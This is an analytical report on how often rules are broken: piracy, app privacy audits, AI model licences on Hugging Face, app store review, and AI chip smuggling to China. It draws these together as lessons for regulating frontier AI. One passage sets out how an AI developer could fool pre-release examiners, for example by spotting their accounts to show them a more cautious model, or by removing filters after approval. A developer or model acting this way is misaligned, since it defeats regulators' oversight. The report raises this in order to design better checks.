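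National income explained little of the variation in software piracy after accounting for the quality of a country's institutions, internet costs and similar factors. Moscow and Sydney had almost the same income per person, but 56% of machines in Moscow ran pirated software, against 15% in Sydney. These correlations cannot separate the effect of fear of enforcement from that of respect for the law, since both tend to be stronger where courts work well. They do suggest that one country's piracy rate is a poor guide to another's, which matters for AI rules because China, the EU and California enforce theirs in very different settings.

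### Many small users and ten large companies

Counts like these work best when many similar users each make a private decision. With about 3,900 inspected truckers, chance would move the 57% figure by less than two points, so the main doubt is whether truckers resemble other users. The figures are good evidence that a quarter or more of small users may go unlicensed when a licence costs money, enforcement is limited and nobody else checks.

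These counts are weak evidence about large companies. Athey and Stern left out organisations that bought Windows under bulk contracts, partly because the contracts varied so much that abuse was hard to define. BSA's surveys did cover businesses, but its rate combines them with households and doesn't show how many companies broke the rules. Unlike a driver using the radio under a nickname, a frontier developer has a known address, lawyers and a reputation to protect.

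The subtraction method would also miss a single violator among AI developers. Suppose outsiders estimate from chip sales that all frontier training in a year used 100 units of computation, give or take 10, and registered developers declare 99. The undeclared amount could be anywhere from zero to 11 units. A secret run of one unit could be large enough to matter, but the estimate would be too imprecise to detect it.

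Checking every developer would remove that error but leave a small sample. Ten companies that each had an independent 25% chance of breaking the rule in a given year would all comply in about one year out of 18, so one year of full compliance would not rule out a chance that high.

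## Technical audits of app stores and AI model licences

BSA estimated software copying by subtracting one uncertain figure from another. Researchers can measure compliance more directly when they can examine the product itself. Anyone can install a phone app, record what it sends over the internet and compare that with what its developer declared. Researchers have done this for thousands of apps, and have also compared the licences of AI models with those of the programs that use them. These audits can show that a product breaks a rule, but rarely whether its maker knew.

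### Children's apps and American privacy law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law, requires apps for children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting most personal information. In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) tested 5,855 of the most popular free children's apps on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones. All were in a Google programme whose members promise to obey COPPA. The researchers ran each app on a phone for ten minutes while a program tapped the screen at random, and they logged what data the app read and where it sent them. Random taps cannot give a parent's verifiable consent, so any app that sent out a child's location during the test did so without it.

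About 57% of the apps potentially broke the law. The problems behind that figure vary a great deal in seriousness, and many apps had more than one:

| Behaviour | Share of apps |
|---|---|
| Sent location or contact details without consent | 4.8% |
| Sent identifiers to companies whose terms forbid use in children's apps | 18.8% |
| Sent a resettable advertising ID along with a permanent one, against Google's terms | 39.0% |
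| Sent personal data without standard encryption | 40.0% |

Reyes and colleagues described only the first row as clear violations. COPPA lets an app use identifiers to run its own service, and outsiders cannot see what an advertising company does with an identifier it receives. The 57% therefore probably includes some lawful apps. But in a comparison with a human tester, random tapping missed 34% of the data transmissions, so the audit also missed some violations.

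Reyes and colleagues suspected that many violations were unintentional. Developers build apps partly from software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code from other companies that handles jobs such as advertising and crash reports. Facebook's kit had a setting to mark an app as a children's app. Of the 1,280 apps that used the kit, 836 never sent the setting and only 75 consistently sent it as "true". One developer, Libii, marked one of its princess games as a children's app and another as not, which looks like carelessness. Another, Tiny Lab, sent GPS coordinates to advertisers from 81 of the 82 apps tested. Tiny Lab could have copied a single mistake from app to app, but targeted advertising pays better than untargeted advertising, so developers had a financial reason not to look closely.

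Apps with outside certification did no better than the rest, although their developers face more lenient enforcement. The researchers found that of 237 apps certified by organisations approved by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, 24 (10.1%) sent location or contact details without consent, about double the rate for all the apps studied. TRUSTe had certified ten of the 24, and without its apps the rate falls to 6.6%, so certified apps were probably no worse than the rest. AI bills that rely on outside auditors could run into the same problem.

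### Privacy labels that developers fill in themselves

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to provide a "privacy label" stating what data an app collects and why. Google's equivalent, the data safety section, became mandatory in July 2022. Both companies rely on developers to report this information accurately.

Several teams have compared these declarations with what apps do. Xiao, Li and colleagues (*Lalaine*, 2022) ran iPhone apps and checked the data they sent against their labels. Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (*Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, 2024) tested Android apps in a similar way. Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (*AVP-Inspect*, 2026) built a device that emulated a Bluetooth mouse to test apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset, which has no interface for automatic testing.

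| Apps tested | Number | Test | Share with a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, 2022 | 5,102 | Data sent, against the label | 67% |
| Android, September 2023 | 3,953 | Data read or sent in five minutes, against the form | 81% |
| Vision Pro, 2026 | 324 | Data sent in 20 minutes, against the label and other privacy documents | 58% |

None of these is a good estimate for app stores as a whole. Xiao and colleagues picked apps that handled sensitive data or whose label contradicted their privacy policy. A different test, summarised in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), found that only 16% of 1,687 iPhone apps sent data without declaring it. The 81% for Android is too high because Arkalakis and colleagues counted data as collected when an app merely read them, while Google requires a declaration only if data leave the phone. They found that 44% of apps sent undeclared data to others,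 but even that may include apps that followed the rules, because Google exempts transfers to a developer's service providers and transfers that the user has agreed to. The Vision Pro figure depends on whether it includes the 77 of 324 apps that sent nothing during the test. Of the remaining 247, 188 (76%) had a discrepancy.

Comparing documents with each other can produce even higher figures. Ali and Balash (2023), in *Honesty is the Best Policy*, used language models to read the privacy policies of 474,669 iPhone apps. Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, 97% had a policy that indicated otherwise. But many developers copy a policy from a template, so the error may be in the policy rather than the label. *PrivPRISM* (2026) reports discrepancies in all 50 Android games checked manually, but these were selected for having the worst compliance scores.

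### How much of the mislabelling is honest error

Much of the undeclared data went to companies whose software kits the developers had installed. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of discrepancies to outside code and the rest to the app's own code. On the Vision Pro, developers themselves did only 9.1% of the data collection that privacy policies left out. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides that kit makers had written to help developers fill in the privacy label, and found 14 incomplete, wrong or vague. For example, the analytics company Flurry collected precise locations from 76 apps but did not tell developers in its guide to declare location.

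Some developers also declare too much, which is hard to explain as evasion. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues found both over-reporting and under-reporting in a study of 1.1 million Android apps. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) classed 11% of forms in a sample of 70 as over-reporting and 13% as under-reporting. These rates are weak evidence that confusion pushes developers in both directions about equally, because they come from reading the forms, and the under-reporters include the messaging app Signal, which may collect very little.

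Xiong and colleagues wrote to the developers of 119 Vision Pro apps with violations and got 10 replies. Two developers agreed to improve their declarations, and four had relied on what the kit makers told them. Others argued that their labels already covered the data, or disputed the researchers' classification. Developers who had hidden something on purpose were probably less likely to reply, so the replies make the group look more honest than it is.

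Honest error, including carelessness, probably explains more than half of the discrepancies in these audits. Developers should know what their own code does, so the share of discrepancies that comes from that code (9% to 41%) is a rough guide to how much could be deliberate. It could be too high, because developers also misread the categories, or too low, because some install an advertising kit knowing what data it collects. Honest mistakes can also go uncorrected for months. Of the 3,363 Android apps with discrepancies in March 2023, only 81 had fixed them by June.

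Compute thresholds could lead to similar mistakes, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may have to rely on the supplier's figure for how much compute the original training run used.

### Licences lost between AI models and applications

Many developers publish AI models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, under licences that say what others may do with them. Permissive licences such as MIT allow almost any use if the user keeps the copyright notice. Other licences forbid commercial use. Some licences written for AI models, including Google's for its Gemma models, ban particular uses and require anyone who shares the model to include the terms.

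Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked whether programmers keep these terms when they build applications and publish the code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. They searched the code for commands that load a particular model, then compared the model's licence with the application's. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, the licences conflicted in 128,568, or 35.5%. The paper says that in all of these the application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones, but its own breakdown puts that group at about 34% of links, since some conflicts were of other kinds.

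The larger uncertainty is whether most of these conflicts broke a licence. About 85% of them paired a model under an AI-specific licence with an application under a permissive one. When the researchers applied an earlier study's compatibility rules to the links between models and applications, the conflict rate was 1.1%, and under the European Commission's rules it was 3.2%. Those rules probably miss real violations because they were not designed for AI licences. But the 35.5% may include many applications that broke no licence. A typical application contains a command to download the model from Hugging Face, not a copy of the model. Its author arguably has not passed the model on, and a permissive licence on the author's own code does not change the model's terms. Without the pairings of AI-specific and permissive licences, the rate falls to 5.3%.

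Almost none of this looks like evasion, because the application's licence is public, next to code that names the model. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that choosing a different licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts, which they blamed on convenience, poor awareness of licence terms and possibly the platforms' default settings. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences loosened as developers modified each other's models, and suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. In the deterrence model's terms, some developers may know the rule and expect no penalty. Neither study surveyed developers about what they knew. Deliberate disregard seems most likely in the 8,980 links where a model licensed only for non-commercial use was used in an application whose licence allows commercial use, since those developers had the most to gain.

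A follow-up study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences, the easiest kind to obey, and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the same supply chains. Among applications that used a model with complete documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice.

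The obvious explanation for the missing licence text is ignorance or indifference. A developer gains nothing by leaving out a short text file, and someone who uploads their own model cannot break their own licence. The omission harms later users, who cannot pass on a notice they never received. The gap between GitHub and Hugging Face suggests that website design matters a lot. GitHub offers to add a licence file when a programmer creates a project, while a Hugging Face licence label is a line of metadata. Part of the gap may arise because people who write applications have more experience with software licences than people who upload models.

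### A tracking rule that the phone enforces

The rules on labels and licences mostly depend on people choosing to follow them. In April 2021 Apple introduced a rule that the iPhone itself enforces. An app must ask permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps, and if the user refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier from the app.

Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, collected versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after Apple's new privacy rules, and could test both versions of 1,685. They ran the newer versions on a phone set to refuse tracking. The share of apps sending the advertising identifier fell from 26.0% to zero.

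Apple's policy also forbids "fingerprinting", or identifying a phone from details such as its model, language and network, but the phone does not block it. Nine apps sent such details to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, whose servers sent back an identifier that worked across apps. The researchers reported this to Apple in November 2021. By February 2022, some of the apps they rechecked were still doing it, and others had added encryption that hid the contents of the exchange. The timing makes deliberate concealment more likely here than in the label audits, although companies also encrypt data for ordinary reasons.

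Nine apps are 0.5% of those tested, but the true share that use fingerprinting could be much higher, because the test could not detect a company that fingerprints phones on its own servers without sending an identifier back. The newer versions sent more of the data that fingerprinting relies on, with the share of apps transmitting the phone's model rising from 60% to 75%. The average number of tracking libraries per app hardly changed, from 3.7 to 3.6. Apple's rule stopped one method of tracking completely, but the data do not show how many developers switched to another.

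### What app review lets through

Apple and Google also review apps before listing them, which makes their stores the closest everyday equivalent of deployment licensing. Both ban apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. In January 2026, the *TTP Report* (2026) from the American watchdog Campaign for Accountability identified 55 such "nudify" apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Users had downloaded them more than 700 million times, and the stores listed some as suitable for children, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). Apple said it had removed 28 after the watchdog and CNBC contacted it, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026).

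In April the group reported that the stores were still approving some of these apps and sometimes steering users to them. Nearly 40% of the top results for search terms such as "nudify" could create altered images of women, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026). That figure describes search results, so it doesn't show what share of banned apps passed review. The 47 apps in Apple's store are a negligible fraction of its roughly two million, but their downloads show that this fraction is a poor measure of harm. Some of the makers may not have hidden anything, since a face-swapping app can look harmless to a reviewer who never asks it for a nude image. AI models are hard to audit for the same reason, because a dangerous ability may appear only when somebody asks for it in the right way.

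Apple and Google publish large numbers as evidence that review works. Apple reported that in 2024 it reviewed about 7.8 million submissions, rejected 1.9 million (roughly a quarter), and closed about 146,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns. Google said that in the same year it blocked 2.36 million apps that broke its rules and banned 158,000 developer accounts.

These figures leave out violations that nobody caught, so they don't measure how many bad apps got through. Rejections also include apps that crashed or lacked information, and a developer who submits the same faulty app three times can add three rejections. Bans are just as hard to interpret. Google banned 333,000 accounts in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2024, while the number of blocked apps hardly changed. The number of dishonest developers probably didn't halve in a year, and a banned developer who opens a new account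 can be counted twice if the store doesn't verify identities. Measuring what gets through would require testing a random sample of approved apps.

### Three companies that got round review

Large companies have also evaded app review on purpose. Uber's iPhone app contained code that could recognise a phone even after its owner had deleted the app, which Apple's rules prohibited. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber had hidden this behaviour from anyone near Apple's headquarters, where it expected the reviewers to be. Apple staff elsewhere noticed, and in 2015 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, threatened to remove the app. Uber then stopped.

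Facebook avoided the review altogether. Apple gives companies an "enterprise certificate" to install internal apps on their employees' phones without going through the App Store. Facebook used its certificate to distribute an app that monitored what people did on their phones, and paid members of the public, including teenagers, to install it. TechCrunch, a technology news site, revealed this in January 2019. Apple cancelled the certificate, which disabled Facebook's internal iPhone apps for about a day.

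In August 2020 Apple approved a version of Fortnite that contained a dormant payment system designed to bypass Apple's 30% commission. After approval, the game's maker, Epic Games, switched the system on from its own servers. Apple removed the game within hours, and Epic, which had wanted a public fight over the commission, sued the same day. A judge later ordered Epic to pay Apple the 30% commission it had avoided. That payment alone would not be much of a deterrent, but losing access to iPhone users cost Epic far more. Fortnite did not return to Apple's American store until 2025.

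Apple's review caught none of the three. These cases show that a famous company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will sometimes deceive a gatekeeper when the gain is large enough, which weakens the case for assuming that frontier developers would always comply. They don't provide a rate of evasion, because nobody knows how many companies have done the same undetected.

A licensing agency that tested AI models before release would face similar tactics. A developer that could recognise the examiners' accounts or network addresses could give them a more cautious model than the public gets, much as Uber did using location. If the licence covered only public release, the developer could use an unapproved model inside the company or offer it privately to selected customers. It could also get approval for a model and then remove a safety filter, connect the model to new tools or train it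 further.

Approval covers only the version that the examiners tested, under the conditions in which they tested it. A licence could specify the model's exact weights (the numbers that training produces) and list the changes that require a new test. Checking the weights would not reveal that the developer had later switched off a filter, because the weights would stay the same. To detect that, examiners would have to keep testing the public service after release, using accounts that the developer could not distinguish from those of ordinary users.

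## Estimates of smuggled AI chips

Researchers estimate chip smuggling from court cases, press investigations and guesses about what those miss, so the estimates are rough. The export rules on AI chips are still the closest precedent for frontier AI controls, because they require a licence to export the main input to frontier models. A fairly small number of companies and traders have broken these rules on a very large scale.

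In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips above set levels of computing performance and data-transfer speed. In October 2023 it tightened the limits to cover more chips, including two that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original limits.

### Alleged diversions

The most detailed estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It covers chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice that is generally lawful.

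Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total twice, once from evidence of diversion from lawful channels and once from evidence of resale inside China.

To estimate diversion, it listed cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had alleged, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Because chips differ in computing capacity, it converted the counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same capacity. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The largest case involves about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or roughly 140,000 H100-equivalents (40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000).

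| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People linked to Super Micro, a server maker | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea; a co-founder denies the charges |
| Megaspeed, a cloud company | 50,000 | 111,000 | Under investigation; denies smuggling |
| Aperia, a cloud company | 10,000 | 10,000 | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Nine smaller cases | about 19,000 | about 18,000 | A plea deal supports one, with 1,776 chips |
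| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | Mostly unproven |

The rows don't add up exactly because Epoch AI rounded them. Two cases make up about 90% of the total, so its accuracy depends heavily on them. Without Megaspeed, whose chips Nvidia says it has since located, the total would fall to about 171,000.

### From known cases to a total

The known cases are only part of the total, so Epoch AI divided them by an assumed detection rate. The median was 25%, with a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 10% and 80%. (A note in the same report puts the upper end at 60%.)

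Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expected chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of rate. Dividing 282,000 by 0.8 gives about 350,000, and dividing it by 0.1 gives 2.8 million. The median rate of 25% gives about 1.1 million, but Epoch AI's published median estimate of diverted chips is about 530,000 because Epoch AI discounted the allegations before dividing.

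It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It then cut everything by about 20% to allow for inaccurate reporting. Taking the midpoint of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

| Detection rate | All allegations counted in full | Allegations discounted first |
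|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

The last column is close to the result of Epoch AI's simulation, which has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The two medians differ somewhat because the simulation draws each uncertain number at random thousands of times instead of using midpoints.

Using a single detection rate for all cases may be the weakest part of the method. Large schemes leave more invoices, involve more people and draw more attention, so investigators probably find a larger share of them. If they find 90% of the computing power in schemes as large as the biggest two and 10% of the rest, the undiscounted total would be 252,000 ÷ 0.9 + 30,000 ÷ 0.1, or 580,000, about half of what a uniform 25% rate gives. However, investigations take years, so schemes that were running in 2025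 may not have been discovered by the time Epoch AI published in April 2026.

### Vendors multiplied by volume

The resale estimate starts with sales to buyers in China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so sellers have little reason to hide from customers, and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. One of these vendors said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

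From such reports, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Values from the middle of those ranges give:

75 vendors × 1,600 chips = 120,000 chips

Some buyers import chips through their own shell companies instead of using a vendor. Epoch AI guessed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the visible market, which raises the total to about 146,000. A few very large sellers could make the real figure much higher. The Financial Times reported that one, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips between April and July 2025, when the US was also restricting the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had made for China.

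Both inputs are uncertain, so their product ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips at the low ends to 1.8 million at the high ends. The resale simulation through 2025 produced a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then blended the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion because indictments give quantities for some of those cases. The result was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The blend is closer to the resale figure despite the extra weight on diversion, because a high draw from either simulation raises an average more than a low draw lowers it. For example, if two independent estimates are each equally likely to be 300, 600 or 1,500, both have a median of 600, but the median of their average is 900.

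Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two estimates have independent errors. But they share some evidence, since several cases appear in both tables and the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may include some from the Super Micro case. The published interval is therefore probably a little too narrow. Epoch AI says the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000, although its simulation gives a slightly more than 5% chance that it is lower.

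### Other estimates of the total

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, adds an estimate for 2025.

| H100-equivalents smuggled (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
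|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ mostly in which chips they assume were smuggled. CNAS assumed that about a third of the 2024 chips were A100s, an older model with less than a third of an H100's computing capacity, while ChinaTalk treated them all as H100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were B200s or similar chips. The estimated numbers of chips are closer, at 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk combined and 466,000 for Epoch AI.

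This agreement is weaker support than it appears because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk copied its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of vendors and their sales from the same CNAS model. If CNAS misjudged the market, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

A single news story can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 chips after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. More recent allegations could have a similar effect. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, said she helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, adds that nobody knows how many of these chips were also among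 Megaspeed's purchases. If the claim is true and there is no overlap, the number of chips in known allegations would rise from 157,000 to nearly 400,000.

### A third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's

The same smuggled chips are a large share of one total and a small share of another:

| Base | Smuggled share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI computing power, end of 2025 | about 3% | Epoch AI |
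| Computing power located in China, end of 2025 | about a third | Epoch AI |
| Computing power China can use, including chips rented abroad | about 16% | ChinaTalk |
| Training capacity China acquired during 2024 | 10% (range 1–40%) | CNAS |

The smuggled share of China's computing power is the better measure of how badly smuggling undermines the policy, since the policy is meant to limit that computing power. The 3% is closer to a noncompliance rate, but not exactly one, because the world total includes chips that never leave the United States and chips that companies design for their own use.

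None of the three estimates gives the share of buyers or exporters who broke the law. Calculating that share would require a count of the companies that trade in controlled chips. The share is probably small, since 12 cases cover all the diversions on Epoch AI's list, but a small share of traders can smuggle a lot of chips.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; a sales manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors said the three conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China, starting around October 2023, the month Washington tightened the controls.

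AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. According to the indictment, Sun was a "fixer" who lied to a Commerce Department officer trying to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

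Sun's guilty plea does not establish how many chips were smuggled. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of servers to China, about a fifth of the total, all in April and May 2025. According to the indictment, most of the servers the buyer ordered went on to China, so Epoch AI assumed that at least half did.

The clearest warning sign was the size of the orders. According to the indictment, the company buying the servers could not have stored or used so many. Grunewald writes that the reported buyer, a firm in Bangkok, received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of such capacity. The seller was in a good position to ask about the buyer's power supply, and could have seen the problem by comparing it with the order.

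The Commerce Department put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to this buyer long before the indictment. But the inspection in which Sun lied took place in December 2025, more than two years after the scheme began. The case is therefore a poor example of quick detection, although the investigation did eventually reveal shipments going back years, as Epoch AI's reasoning about repeat offenders predicts.

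### Missing chips at Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company founded in 2023, is weaker. No court has ruled on whether it smuggled anything. Between its founding and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees.

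The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after finding suspicious activity while monitoring chip exports, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American officials and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed together. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

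Nvidia also checked Megaspeed's stock at the government's request and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. It could not find the other 50,000, which are the ones on Epoch AI's list. According to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Nvidia later said, in November 2025, that everything was where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but not how many chips were there. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it "counted every one".

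Other findings make these assurances hard to accept without an outside count. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had understated Megaspeed's purchases through hardware partners by 50,000 chips in a figure it gave American officials. If those 50,000 are the chips Nvidia could not find, it could have located everything on its own list while more than a third of the imports were missing.

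Malaysian trade records show another 17,544 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $787 million, arriving at Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company. Nvidia says the ban is still in place and that the Commerce Department has allowed it to send replacement parts. The records suggest that the ban failed to keep chips away from Megaspeed, but they don't show that Nvidia itself broke it, because server makers sell most Nvidia systems.

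Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A complete count by serial number would be better evidence than any statement so far, if someone other than Megaspeed can check it. The Commerce Department has put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them, according to Shilov's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026).

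### Serial numbers in loan filings

Lenders accidentally exposed another group of AI servers, which companies in China had pledged as collateral for loans. The lenders' filings with the central bank listed the servers' serial numbers. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how reporters matched those numbers with records on the websites of two server makers, Super Micro and Gigabyte.

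Nearly 400 servers were traced to companies with ties to Alice Huang and her family. Most contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 contained Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow China to buy. The H200 has been legal to export to China since December 2025, but many of the filings predate the change. Super Micro said it does not do business with these companies, and Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter.

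At the usual eight chips per server, this is about 3,200 chips, less than 1% of any of the estimated totals. The method is more interesting than the quantity. Borrowers had a reason to describe their equipment accurately, because the loan depended on it, and the lender reported the details to somebody else. Employers' reports expose false tax returns in a similar way, but here nobody receiving the reports was looking for export violations.

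### After the Senate hearing

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of chip diversion. The admission matters because Nvidia has lobbied for years to sell more chips to China, so it has an interest in playing smuggling down. Huang was speaking about smuggling in general and gave no number.

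Huang conceded much less about Megaspeed. His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and says that Huang did not believe Megaspeed was doing so. Huang told senators that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff look inside some boxes. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) adds that the same visits found no evidence for the claims of diversion, but an inspection that cannot open every box would be unlikely to find any.

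Huang also had a personal conflict of interest. He had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American officials believe to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies that she is one. *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in a closed interview with House committees two days before the hearing.

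The Justice Department has brought no charges against Nvidia or Huang. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that there was "absolutely" no evidence that either had committed a crime, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). He did not rule out charges if evidence emerges, as Ma notes in *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (2026). The department is still investigating Megaspeed. In mid-November it counted 17 people charged with chip smuggling in six investigations since President Trump returned to office.

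The investigations could change the estimates considerably. If they confirm that 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips went to China, the discounted total of known cases in the rough calculation above would rise from 153,000 to about 197,000. If the chips are all in Malaysia, the total would fall to about 109,000. At a 25% detection rate, these totals imply 790,000 and 430,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, respectively.

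### Do the controls fail?

CNAS concluded in 2025 that smuggling was probably large enough to "significantly" undermine the controls. The later estimates support this. ChinaTalk estimated that China had smuggled in about as much computing power as it had legally bought from foreign companies, roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents of each. At the top of Epoch AI's range, most of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025 was smuggled.

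Smuggling is also profitable. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, while the annual budget for enforcing all American export controls was $55 million. In the deterrence model, G was very large and p was small.

The higher price also supports the opposite view, that the controls make chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. Nvidia does not repair smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk doubts how well they would work in very large clusters. ChinaTalk estimated that China had about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, even counting smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. But CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is evidence against severe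 scarcity at that time.

Testing either view requires knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. If they would have bought another 3 million H100-equivalents, smuggling replaced about 22% of what the controls blocked. If they would have bought only 1 million more, it replaced about 66%. An eighth of the world's computing power looks low for the second-largest economy and the main rival to the American AI industry, so the 3 million figure seems more plausible. The controls have probably reduced China's supply substantially, while leaking far more than intended.

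Smuggling also grew when Washington tightened the rules. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, when the government temporarily restricted the H20 as well. The estimated number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. Much of the threefold increase in H100-equivalents came from smugglers switching to more powerful chips, which they would probably have done even without the tighter rules.

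Some features of the market in smuggled chips don't carry over to frontier developers, which are much easier to find. Many of the people breaking the export rules live outside the United States, the resale is legal where it takes place, and a chip can pass through several owners. The role of insiders at established companies does carry over, as does the role of sellers who profit from an order and so have little reason to ask what it is for.

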